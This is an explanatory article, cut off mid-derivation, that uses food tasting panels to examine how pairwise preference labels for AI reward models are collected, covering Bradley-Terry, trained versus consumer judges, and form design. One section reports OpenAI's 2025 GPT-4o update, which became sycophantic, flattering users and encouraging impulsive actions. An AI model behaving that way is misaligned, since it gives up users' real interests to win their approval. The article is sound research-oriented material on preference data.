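# What Food and Fragrance Tasting Panels Teach About Collecting Pairwise Preference Labels

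## Pairwise labels, reward models and their origin in food tasting

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on comparisons. A paid worker, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a pairwise preference label. Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. They then use the scores to train the chatbot or to pick its better answers.

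Food and fragrance companies have collected the same kind of judgement for most of a century. Their discipline, sensory evaluation, uses designed tests with human judges to measure how people perceive products and how much they like them. A brewery that changes its malt supplier, for example, may want to know whether anyone can taste the change and whether drinkers mind it. The two questions need different judges and tests, and practitioners have worked out rules for both. This work is directly linked to AI, because most reward models use a formula named after two statisticians who developed it for taste tests.

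### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A reads, "Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." Response B reads, "Soft-boiled eggs make a lovely breakfast! Six or seven minutes suits most people, though a large egg straight from the fridge needs longer." An annotator picks A. The label contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. An annotator who wanted a short answer and one who clicked without reading to the end would leave identical records. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models from human feedback, also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

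To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A chosen over B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, judges should choose A three times in four. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same probability.

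A neural network's output can be negative, so reward models work with the logarithm of the strength. If sA = ln a and sB = ln b, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. In the example sA is ln 3, or about 1.10, and sB is 0. The logistic function of 1.10 is again 0.75. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. A score of 1.10 therefore has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device.

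Lambert describes the training in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book. Developers take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The model scores both responses in a labelled pair, and the formula turns the difference into a probability for the annotator's choice. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the loss is 0.29 if the label favours A and 1.39 if it favours B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences.

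The formula cannot represent circular preferences, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. If judges tend to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices, because strengths always put the items in a single order.

A reward model also scores responses that no annotator has seen, so whatever annotators consistently favour will affect those scores, whether or not the developers wanted it to. Lambert's *Lecture 8* says the score reflects helpfulness and honesty, but also length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the interface the annotator used. Developers then optimise the chatbot hard against that score, so the conditions under which people make the choices matter.

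### Taste tests at an agricultural station

By 1950 American food laboratories had trouble comparing results. Dawson and Harris (1951), in *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality*, a bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture, describe methods so varied that one group's findings might not agree with another's. In the 300 references they reviewed, researchers scored eggs from 0 to 10, from 1 to 10, from 0 to 8 and from 1 to 5, and the best mark was 5 on some five-point scales and 1 on others. The Department's home economics bureau held a three-day conference in Washington that January to work towards standard procedures. The agenda included the selection and training of judges, the time of day, the coding of samples and the ventilation of the judging room.

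The Research and Marketing Act of 1946 funded part of that work. It also funded a contract with another federal agency, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, for research on the statistics of taste testing. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry did the research at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station in Blacksburg. They reported to the Bureau in 1951 and 1952 and published their method in the journal Biometrika in 1952.

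Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, explained to food technologists why they might prefer comparisons to scores. Some judges spread their scores over the whole scale, while others stay within a narrow band. A sample's score also depends on which other samples are tasted with it. He quoted two food researchers who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick", because a wide gap between two samples would shrink when a better third sample was added. Fatigue also limits how many samples a person can taste in one sitting. A paired comparison is less demanding because the judge only has to rank two samples.

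The 1952 paper included a small example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each taster judged every pair of diets five times. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) presents the example with its figures.

| | Times chosen, taster 1 | Times chosen, taster 2 | Strength, taster 1 | Strength, taster 2 | Strength, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
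| Diet 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Diet 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Bradley traces the large overall effect in the data to disagreement between the tasters. The formula gives a probability of 0.90 that the first taster chooses diet 2 over diet 1, and 0.36 for the second. The pooled strengths give 0.63, which describes neither taster. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels of many annotators averages their preferences in the same way.

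The formula is useful because it can estimate preferences between items that nobody compared. In Bradley's other worked example, a taste test of four variations of one product, no judge compared the third variation with the fourth. Judges had compared each of them with the other two, and from those results the formula estimates a chance of about 62% that the third would be chosen over the fourth. A reward model depends far more on this kind of inference. The taste test had at least 54 comparisons for each pair that judges compared. In reward modelling, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. The reward model has to compensate by learning which features of a text are associated with being chosen.

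In Bradley's fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests, the formula usually described real choices well. Where it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever that product came up. His experience is encouraging for tests of four versions of the same product, but it is weaker support for applying the formula to AI responses, which can differ in accuracy, length and tone all at once.

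*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the late 1920s. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently, and it is now named after them.

### Bradley's four kinds of panel

Bradley's 1953 paper discusses the tasters before it presents any formulas. It divides taste panels into four types by purpose, which determines how many judges a panel needs and how much training they should have.

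| Purpose of the panel | Size | Training and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting differences between samples | Usually small; three to ten good judges | Usually rather intensive training; each judge must show that they can repeat their judgements |
| Quality control of a few specified products | Can be quite small | Long-standing panels with more experience than difference panels |
| Consumer preference | Large | None; members must represent the market of interest |
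| Quality evaluation, as in official grading | A very small number of official graders | Graders try to keep to one scoring system over long periods |

Bradley preferred a handful of proven judges to a larger untried group for detecting differences. He required each judge to be consistent, but did not always require the judges to agree with one another. He wanted proven judges because, when a panel reports no difference, statistics alone cannot show whether the samples are alike or the judges cannot taste what separates them. A company that wants to know whether an insecticide has tainted its fruit therefore has to establish that its judges could notice the taint.

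Quality-control panels look for unwanted variation in products that should stay the same. Bradley wrote that these panels do no preference testing. He suggested charting each judge's performance from day to day, along with that of the panel as a whole.

Consumer panels are the opposite in nearly every respect. They measure liking, so members need no training and usually no standards to judge against. But the members need to resemble the people who will buy the product. Bradley advised simple procedures and few items.

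Official graders, unlike all the others, give an absolute score. Their scores are used in certain United States Standards for Grades, usually as one part of a longer evaluation. Consistency over long periods is especially important because a grade has to mean the same thing from one year to the next.

Laboratory and consumer panels were already firmly separated when Bradley wrote. The 1950 conference covered only laboratory work and left out the untrained panels that market analysts used to forecast sales. Heintz and Kader later kept this separation in *Procedures for the Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops*, assigning the detection and description of differences to laboratory panels and preferences to consumers.

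### The formula in machine learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley-Terry formula to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and indicated which they preferred. The paper explains the formula by comparing it to the Elo ratings of chess players.

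The researchers gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs, at an average of three to five seconds per pair. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, whereas a taste panel leader of Bradley's school would have tested the judges to find out how often this happened.

About an hour of human feedback was still enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But viewers can often see within seconds which of two clips is closer to a backflip, so developers can learn little from this success about tasks where recognising the better answer takes knowledge or patience.

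Later accounts of the Bradley-Terry model often omit food tasting. Sun and colleagues say the model was originally developed for matching players in games, and they cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for the aim of ranking sports teams. That description fits Zermelo's work on chess, but the 1952 paper grew out of taste testing and used pork as its example. Fang and colleagues survey applications in four fields: sports analytics, social choice, psychometrics and machine learning.

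A missing credit does little harm by itself, but the quality of the labels depends on how much of the practice around the formula developers adopted along with it. The basic formula takes the choices as given, with no term for a judge who is tired or cannot tell the samples apart. Statisticians later added terms for the order of presentation and for ties, but food laboratories dealt with most such problems before the analysis began, by how they chose judges and ran sessions. A developer can implement the formula in three lines of code without adopting any of these practices.

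### Who compares AI responses

In 2025 and 2026, the judges come from several sources, which a developer may combine. Some are contractors or trainers who work for an AI company. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human trainers to rate responses, much as Google uses thousands of raters to test its search results.

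A growing share of labelers are specialists. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor, one of the larger suppliers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Many of these people write out what a good answer must contain or rate conversations against a list of criteria, rather than choosing between two responses. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), they include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do the work in their off-hours.

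Chatbot raters' working conditions can be far from those of a tasting laboratory. One former content marketer told 凤凰网 that on a Sunday evening Mercor offered her a project rating chatbot conversations, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's account, and other projects may run differently.

Ordinary users also supply comparisons. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two responses and asked which they prefer. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare the answers of two models, and the company behind it now sells such testing to businesses. Lambert puts the company's revenue in 2026 at an annual rate of about $100 million.

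Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of a person. Lambert reports that many teams new to the method skip human data and rely on AI feedback or on reward models that others have already trained. He adds that the exact balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the latest models.

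## Deciding whether to ask for analysis or for liking

Before a food company recruits tasters, it decides what it wants to find out. The test method must match that objective, a rule Lawless (2013) calls the central dogma of sensory evaluation in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*. Companies use most tests to find out whether people can perceive any difference between two products, what the difference is, or which product they like.

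Laboratories ask the first two questions of analytic judges, the screened and usually trained members of a laboratory panel. They ask the third of hedonic consumers, untrained users of the product who report only liking or preference. AI developers often ask a single group of annotators which of two responses is better, and that question can call for analysis, liking or both.

### One change, three questions

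Take the brewery that changes its malt supplier. To learn whether anyone can taste the change, it runs a discrimination test, such as the triangle test. Each judge gets three coded glasses, two of them holding the same beer, and picks the odd one out. Judges who are unsure have to guess, and a guess succeeds one time in three, so 60 guessing judges would produce about 20 correct answers. To count as evidence of a difference, the number of correct answers X from N judges has to satisfy

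(X − N/3 − 0.5) / √(N × 1/3 × 2/3) ≥ 1.645

where 1.645 is a value that pure guessing would reach only about 5% of the time. For 60 judges the threshold is 27. If 27 judges find the odd glass, at least some people can taste the new malt. If only 24 do, the beers may be alike, but Lawless points out that a sloppy test or too few judges could give the same result.

A brewery that wants to know how its beer has changed uses descriptive analysis, in which eight to twelve trained judges rate the strength of each attribute, such as bitterness, from weak to strong. To learn whether drinkers mind the change, it runs a preference test, in which 100 or more regular beer drinkers taste both versions and pick one. With 100 drinkers, at least 61 have to choose the same beer before the brewery can rule out an even split by the usual statistical standard.

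The same questions apply to the two chatbot responses about soft-boiled eggs, the brief A and the chattier B. The table gives invented figures for the answers each question might get.

| Question | Who answers | New malt in a beer | Two responses about eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a difference? | Analytic judges | 31 of 60 find the odd glass, so some people can taste the change | The wording plainly differs; judges have to say whether the advice does |
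| What is the difference? | Trained analytic judges | More bitter, less malty, same colour | B is twice as long and covers large eggs; only A says to cool the egg |
| Which do people like? | Users | 54 of 100 drinkers choose the new beer, too few to show a preference | 70 of 100 people who want a soft yolk choose A |

An ordinary preference label for A would not show whether the annotator noticed that B leaves out the cooling, which is an analytic finding, or just enjoyed the shorter reply.

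Answers about sensory differences do not predict answers about liking. *The effect of macro- and micro-nutrient fortification of biscuits* describes slight sensory differences between enriched and ordinary biscuits, including a stronger smell of rancid fat in some of them. Yet 36 older consumers gave the biscuits similar liking scores. The researchers suggest that many did not detect the smell. The group was also small for a liking test, so the test could have missed a modest difference in liking.

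An unnoticed flaw can do more harm in an AI response than in a biscuit. A baker may decide to ignore a flaw that no customer notices, but a developer cannot ignore a wrong drug dose, because it can hurt a user who liked the response and did not notice the error.

### Why laboratories do not ask trained judges what they like

A trained panel of a dozen people is a poor sample of the market because laboratories choose its members for their working senses, their motivation and their ability to put perceptions into words. Many are employees of the company. Lawless says they need not buy the product, and compares them to measuring instruments. Stone (2018), in *Example food*, disagrees and wants analytic judges to be above-average users, but he too selects for skill, requiring them to prove that they can tell samples apart.

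Training makes the panel even less typical. In one common method, the judges taste a wide range of products in a category and propose words for what they perceive. They then remove words that are redundant or vague, and any that express liking or disliking. A trained panel usually works several times a week, and can become so discriminating that it finds differences of no practical importance to consumers.

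Annotators may go through something similar. Someone who has compared thousands of chatbot responses may be sick of a stock opening that a new user finds friendly. That irritation is a poor guide to what the new user would like.

Lawless also advises against asking consumers for detailed analysis, because they have not learned a common vocabulary. A trainer usually has to teach the meaning of "astringent" with examples, so a hundred untrained people who rate astringency may be rating several different things.

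A further reason for the division is that analysis can change what people like, even when they have had no training.

### What analysis does to liking

The best-known evidence comes from a study of strawberry jam, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared the preferences of 49 college students with experts' ratings. According to a protocol from JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, the study used jams that *Consumer Reports* magazine had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. The magazine based its ranking on the judgments of seven trained sensory panelists.

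The students tasted all five jams. Half of them then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half explained how they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version, the experimenter throws the written reasons away, and a colleague who does not know each student's group collects the ratings. This reduces the pressure on students to make their ratings match their reasons.

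The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11, close to no relationship, among those who had. Wilson and Schooler argue that looking for reasons draws attention to features that are poor guides to quality. A student may mention chunkiness because it is easy to put into words, then give it more weight than it had in their first reaction.

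Their other experiment is closer to annotation. They asked 243 students to choose college courses, and had some of them evaluate every attribute of every course first. These students' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did no such exercise. Wilson and Schooler conclude that rating many attributes can make people's judgements more moderate, so that people distinguish less between the options. Annotation forms that ask for several ratings before the overall choice could have the same effect.

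An obvious weakness of the jam result is that it judges students' liking by a magazine's trained panel. By the rules of sensory evaluation, that is the wrong standard, since students who disagree with the panel are not mistaken about what they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and ran an experiment that needed no experts.

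In one experiment, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Some of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose in private. Writing down reasons changed both the ratings and the choices. Of the 22 women who had given reasons, 14 took a painting, compared with 20 of the 21 who had not.

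The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by two psychologists, raises another objection to the jam study. Most of the students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they were partly explaining memories. In an early version, five students gave reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. Five students are too few to prove much, but annotators can usually reread both responses, so analysis may distort their preferences less than it distorted the students'.

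Food researchers have tested the effect with their usual kind of questionnaire. In 2011, Prescott and colleagues asked some consumers to give a tea drink only an overall liking score, and asked others to rate its sensory attributes as well. Average liking was significantly higher in the first group. Prescott and colleagues argued that attribute questions put people in an analytic frame of mind, which interferes with their response to the drink as a whole.

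If analysis lowered every product's score equally, the same product would still win and pairwise labels would not change. *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation* (Galiñanes Plaza, Saulais and Delarue, 2022) reports a case in which the winner changed. A university cafeteria near Lyon served a different Margherita pizza on each of three days, a week apart. One was homemade, one was readymade, and one, the cafeteria's usual recipe, combined readymade dough with the chef's own sauce. The researchers approached customers who had already put pizza on their trays. Half the questionnaires asked only for a liking score from 0 to 10. The others also asked about tomato flavour, saltiness, fattiness, cheese flavour and softness.

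When 273 people rated a pizza, the length of the questionnaire changed which recipe came first. With the short questionnaire, the homemade pizza scored highest and the readymade one lowest. With the long questionnaire, the usual recipe scored clearly higher than both. Most of the change came from the homemade pizza, which averaged 6.97 on the short form and 5.82 on the long one, after adjustment for queuing time.

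The experiment has limits. Each person rated only one pizza, the groups had 39 to 55 members, and the queue seemed longer on the day of the readymade pizza. The long form did not significantly change the scores for bread. Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues cite three other studies in which the form of the questions did not appear to affect liking, two of which used lists of words to tick.

Evidence from outside food is also uneven. In a visual-choice experiment in *The effect of introspection on judgment and decision making (2016)*, the effect of having to explain depended on how good the explanations were. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports that past research on whether people know how they make such choices is mixed, and that much of it has been criticized for its methods.

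Asking for reasons therefore does not always spoil a preference. The risk seems greatest for people who know little about the subject. Wilson and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing them, while knowledgeable people did not. None of these experiments used chatbot responses. To test whether a long form changes annotators' choices, a developer could copy the cafeteria design, giving a random half of the annotators the long form and the rest a single question.

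### What happens when a form has too few scales

Asking fewer questions causes a problem of its own, which sensory scientists call dumping. A judge who notices something the form doesn't ask about may report it on a scale meant for something else.

The standard demonstration compares a plain sweetened solution with one that has a fruity aroma but no extra sugar. Tasters who have only a sweetness scale tend to rate the scented solution as sweeter. When the experimenter adds a fruitiness scale, much or all of that difference disappears. Without that scale, tasters recorded some of the fruitiness as sweetness because they had nowhere else to record it. Clark and Lawless reported results of this kind in Chemical Senses in 1994.

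Suppose an annotation form has scales for accuracy and for following instructions but not for tone, and the annotator reads a reply that is correct and complete but condescending. If the annotator marks down accuracy instead, the developer will see a factual problem that does not exist and may train the model on the mistaken rating.

A single choice between A and B is the extreme case, because the annotator has to express everything they noticed with one click. That is acceptable if the developer wants an overall reaction, but it becomes a problem if the developer later treats the clicks as measurements of something specific, such as honesty.

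Adding scales reduces dumping by giving each observation a place, but it also encourages the analytic frame of mind that may change liking. Food laboratories avoid this conflict by giving analytic judges a full set of scales and asking consumers only about liking, or at least asking about liking first. Asking about liking first does not fully protect the answer, however. In the cafeteria study, the liking question came first on both forms, but people filled them in while they ate and may have looked ahead.

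### The dispute over untrained analysts

Trained panels are slow and expensive, so companies have an incentive to let consumers do the descriptive work. Researchers have long disputed whether consumers can do it. In a 2017 article in *Food Quality and Preference* that drew several published replies, Gastón Ares and Paula Varela argued that the ban on using consumers as analysts no longer fitted the evidence. With simple methods, such as ticking words on a list or sorting products into groups, consumers often produce results much like a trained panel's. Ares and Varela still saw a role for trained panels, especially where differences between products are small.

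*Effect of Pleurotus ostreatus powder addition in vegetable soup on ß‐glucan content* reports a study in which consumers ticked the words that described each of several soups made with increasing amounts of oyster mushroom powder.

| Words ticked | No powder | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange colour | 97 | 51 | 23 | 8 |
| Dark colour | 7 | 42 | 65 | 70 |
| Smell of carrot | 38 | 24 | 16 | 9 |

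The ticks followed the dose closely, even though the tasters had no training. Liking fell only at the higher doses, although far fewer people already called the soup orange at the low dose.

The case for trained judges rests on tasks harder than noticing that a soup has turned brown, which anyone can do. Stone reports that, in more than 50 years of testing around the world, about 30% of any population could not tell products apart better than by chance, regardless of age, gender or frequency of use. Including these people in an analytic test adds noise and makes a real difference easier to miss. Tick counts also measure an attribute's strength only indirectly, by how many people noticed it. Fiorentini, Kinchla and Nolden (2020), in *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs*, consider data from trained panels more accurately quantified and more useful for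 deciding how to change a product.

Lawless gives a reason to accept consumers' lower sensitivity in some tests. An untrained panel will miss differences that a screened one would catch, but it better predicts what the general population will notice. The choice depends on whether it would be worse to miss a real difference or to report one that most people wouldn't notice.

Both sides have a point, and their evidence mostly concerns different tasks. Consumers do well when the differences between products are large and the words for them are plain. Similarly, an ordinary user can tell whether an AI response is in French, contains a table or answers the question, but usually cannot tell whether a proof has a gap or a contract clause is enforceable. Instructions and practice may help with the first kind of question, but the second kind requires knowledge that a short training session cannot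 supply.

### How the coffee trade split its score

Coffee buyers spent years using a form that mixed analysis and liking before they replaced it. Under the Specialty Coffee Association's 2004 protocol, professional tasters called cuppers marked each coffee on ten attributes, including flavour, acidity, body and balance. The marks added up to a score out of 100, and a coffee needed at least 80 to count as specialty grade.

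For most attributes, the cupper marked quality on a scale from 6 to 10. The form also had scales for the intensity of acidity and body, but these did not count towards the total. A sharp Kenyan coffee and a soft Brazilian one could both earn an 8 for acidity if the cupper thought the acidity suited each coffee. A buyer who saw only the quality marks could not tell which coffee was sharp. The buyer also could not tell whether a low mark meant little acidity or acidity that the cupper disliked.

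The Association's replacement, the Coffee Value Assessment, began as a trial version in 2023. It has separate assessments for a coffee's physical condition, its sensory attributes, the taster's impression of its quality, and outside information such as origin or certification. On the descriptive form, the taster rates intensities and ticks flavour words without saying whether any of them is good. On the affective form, the taster rates impressions of quality on a nine-point scale, and a formula converts these ratings into a score out of 100.

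The Association gave two main reasons for the change. The old form combined description with liking, which sensory scientists had long kept separate. Its single score also relied on everyone agreeing about what makes a coffee good, although people in different markets value different qualities. A buyer can now use another taster's description while disagreeing with the verdict, which was much harder with the old score.

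The reform does not fully meet the stricter rules of food laboratories, because professional cuppers still give the quality scores and one person may fill in both forms. The Association's affective scores therefore show what trained tasters value, which may differ from what ordinary coffee drinkers enjoy. Describing a coffee in detail might also change how much the cupper likes it.

AI developers could make the same partial change at low cost. An annotator could use one form to record how two responses differ and another to record which they prefer. This would make the label easier to interpret and leave less room for dumping, but the annotator would be no more representative of users.

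### Liking at first and liking after use

A well-run liking test can still produce the wrong result if it ends too soon. People may prefer a very sweet drink at the first sip but find it cloying before they finish the glass. Food companies therefore choose between central location tests, where consumers taste the product at a facility under controlled conditions, and home-use tests, where the company sends it to their homes. The whole family may use the product there for an extended period, and the company usually asks for opinions at the end. Lawless describes home-use tests as more expensive and more realistic.

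Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment shows how far a first judgement and a later one can differ. The researchers telephoned the women an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of the 43. They asked each woman whether she still had her poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much she would sell it for. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, scoring −0.26 on a combined scale with an average of zero, compared with 0.26 for the others.

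When they made their choice, the women who had given reasons liked the poster they picked about as much as the others did, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no problem. Wilson and colleagues think the effect of the analysis wore off and the women's usual tastes returned. The study was small and covered one type of product, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

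OpenAI described a related problem in 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

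In May, OpenAI gave a longer account of the training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

A thumbs-up, like a verdict on a first sip, records how a response felt at the time, often before the user has acted on it. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up at once and learn only months later that the plan was poor. The ratings may have accurately recorded immediate liking, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the model served people well over time.

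Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. It also said that none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Without a scale for what the testers had noticed, OpenAI gave their vague impression little weight beside the favourable results.

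OpenAI still described user feedback as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the case is not a reason for developers to ignore users. OpenAI also attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes and did not say how much came from the ratings alone. A food company in the same position would keep the quick test and add a slower one. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking users a few weeks later whether the advice worked and whether they would want the same kind of answer again.

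### What "which response is better?" asks for

Developers' instructions to annotators often ask for both analysis and liking. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reproduces guidelines that define helpful, truthful and harmless responses and explain how to weigh these qualities against each other. Applying these definitions requires analysis, but for borderline cases the guidelines tell annotators to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a question about liking. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, largely let annotators use their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless" that year.

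Annotators are poorly placed to answer the liking question because they usually read prompts that somebody else wrote. Lawless would exclude someone who eats cereal once a year from a test of cereals, but a person in Ohio may be asked to compare two answers about Portuguese inheritance tax and have no use for either. That person can report only what they imagine the user would want, which is neither their own liking nor an analysis of the text.

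"Helpfulness" also causes trouble for analytic judges because it combines accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. Two annotators can agree about each of these qualities and still disagree about which response is more helpful. Descriptive panels avoid terms that combine several attributes, and Lawless gives "creaminess" as an example.

Developers can often avoid the problem by splitting a broad quality into narrower questions and deciding who should answer each.

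| Quality | Question for an analytic judge | Question for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Which statements are false? | None |
| Following instructions | Which of the requested items are missing? | Is this what you meant? |
| Tone | None, unless the developer wants a description | Did you like the way it addressed you? |
| Usefulness to the user | None | Did it help you do what you wanted to do? |
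| Length | Which parts repeat earlier ones? | Was it too short, about right or too long? |
| Clarity | Does it explain its technical terms? | Could you follow it? |

Factual accuracy is the clearest case for analytic judges, although it differs from anything a tasting panel measures. A panel reports perceptions, so if trained judges consistently perceive a beer as bitter, the brewery can call it bitter. But a statement can be false even if every judge accepts it. Judges of accuracy therefore need to know the subject and have time to check sources, as well as being trained to use the form.

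Trained analytic judges can also assess instruction following when the request is explicit. They can check whether a summary has 100 words or a program uses the requested language. But if someone asks for "a short note to my landlord", only that person knows how short and polite it should be.

Users should judge tone and usefulness because the answer depends on the person. A brisk reply may please an engineer and upset someone who has just had a worrying diagnosis. A judge can describe the reply as brisk but cannot settle which reader is right. Usefulness also takes time to become clear, so it is better to ask about it after the user has tried the advice.

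Length and clarity fall between analysis and liking. Food companies measure such attributes on a just-about-right scale, which runs from "not enough" through "just about right" to "too much". The scale works only for simple attributes that consumers can recognise, such as length. The developer also learns from the answers whether to shorten or lengthen the response, which a choice between A and B doesn't show. Clarity is harder to judge, since an expert may find a passage clear only because they already understand the subject. An expert can check whether the passage explains its terms, but a beginner has to say whether the explanation worked.

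Safety is another difficult case. A user may like a response that helps them harm someone else, so liking cannot settle what the model should do. Analytic judges can apply a written rule about dangerous content, but the developer, not the judges, has to decide what the rule should be before labelling starts.

Adding up separate answers about each quality can give a misleading overall score. In a test of meatless nuggets described by Fiorentini and colleagues, consumers gave higher marks for colour and appearance as the share of chickpea flour increased, but overall acceptance tended to fall because people disliked the taste. A developer who wants to know how much each quality matters to users has to estimate it from their overall choices, using statistical methods at the analysis stage.

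Fully separating analysis from liking would require two groups of people and two sets of forms, and many pairs do not need it. If two responses to an arithmetic question differ only in the answer, one competent judge is enough. If two birthday poems both meet the request, what remains to measure is mostly how much users like each one. The paper on the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 makes a similar distinction by labelling preferences as objective or subjective. Pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other more pleasant need the most care, because an annotator who can only pick a winner has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more pleasant response.

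## Screening and training the judges

A laboratory that needs analytic judges can't rely much on candidates' opinions of their own palates. Like Lawless, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), the current international standard for selecting and training panels, treats judges as a measuring instrument that a laboratory has to test before trusting its readings. AI developers have the same problem with annotators, though some accept a degree or a good work record in place of a test.

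### From recruits to a panel

Laboratories first recruit people who are motivated, available and free of any impairment that would affect how they judge the product, such as a weak sense of smell. ISO advises against using employees who are too involved with the product, particularly on the technical or commercial side, because they can bias the results.

Some evidence supports Stone's rule that recruits should be above-average users of the product. *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels' Vocabulary Generation* compared a panel of craft-beer drinkers with a panel of non-drinkers. Before training, the craft-beer drinkers described the beers in more specific and precise words. After brief training, the two panels performed more alike, so experience with a product seems to give recruits an early advantage that training can partly make up for in others.

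The laboratory then tests the recruits' senses. Simple tests detect colour blindness or an inability to taste or smell, but they do not show whether someone can tell two similar beers apart. Recruits therefore also take discrimination tests on the kind of product they will later judge. Stone recommends 30 to 40 trials per person, spread over three or four 90-minute sessions, before the laboratory decides whom to keep. The laboratory then drops the 30% or so who do no better than chance. The trials also train the recruits, who have to learn how to take a test and how to use their senses.

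The number of people a laboratory needs depends on the question.

| Question | Stone's recommended panel |
|---|---|
| Can people tell the products apart? | 20 to 30 qualified judges |
| How do the products differ? | 12 qualified judges, and no fewer than 10 |
| Which product do people like? | 75 to 100 users |

Stone finds that descriptive panels with more than 12 judges increase statistical significance but provide no more information. Analytic judges also repeat their assessments. In his example, 12 judges taste each wine four times, which gives 48 ratings per wine.

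### Bradley's rule for when to stop testing

A fixed number of trials wastes time on candidates who are obviously good or hopeless. Bradley suggested using the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential method, in which the laboratory checks the running total after every trial and stops as soon as the result is clear enough. Lombardi (1951) had already applied the method to choosing tasters in *The sequential selection of judges for organoleptic testing*, a thesis that Bradley co-supervised.

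Bradley used triangle tests and defined a judge's ability as the proportion of tests the judge would get right if testing continued forever. Someone who only guesses has an ability of one third. In his example, the laboratory wants to reject anyone with an ability below 0.40 and accept anyone above 0.65. It allows a 5% risk of accepting a judge whose ability is 0.40 and a 5% risk of rejecting one whose ability is 0.65.

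These limits are lower than they look. Suppose a judge tastes the difference in a share t of the tests and guesses in the rest. Then

p = t + (1 − t)/3

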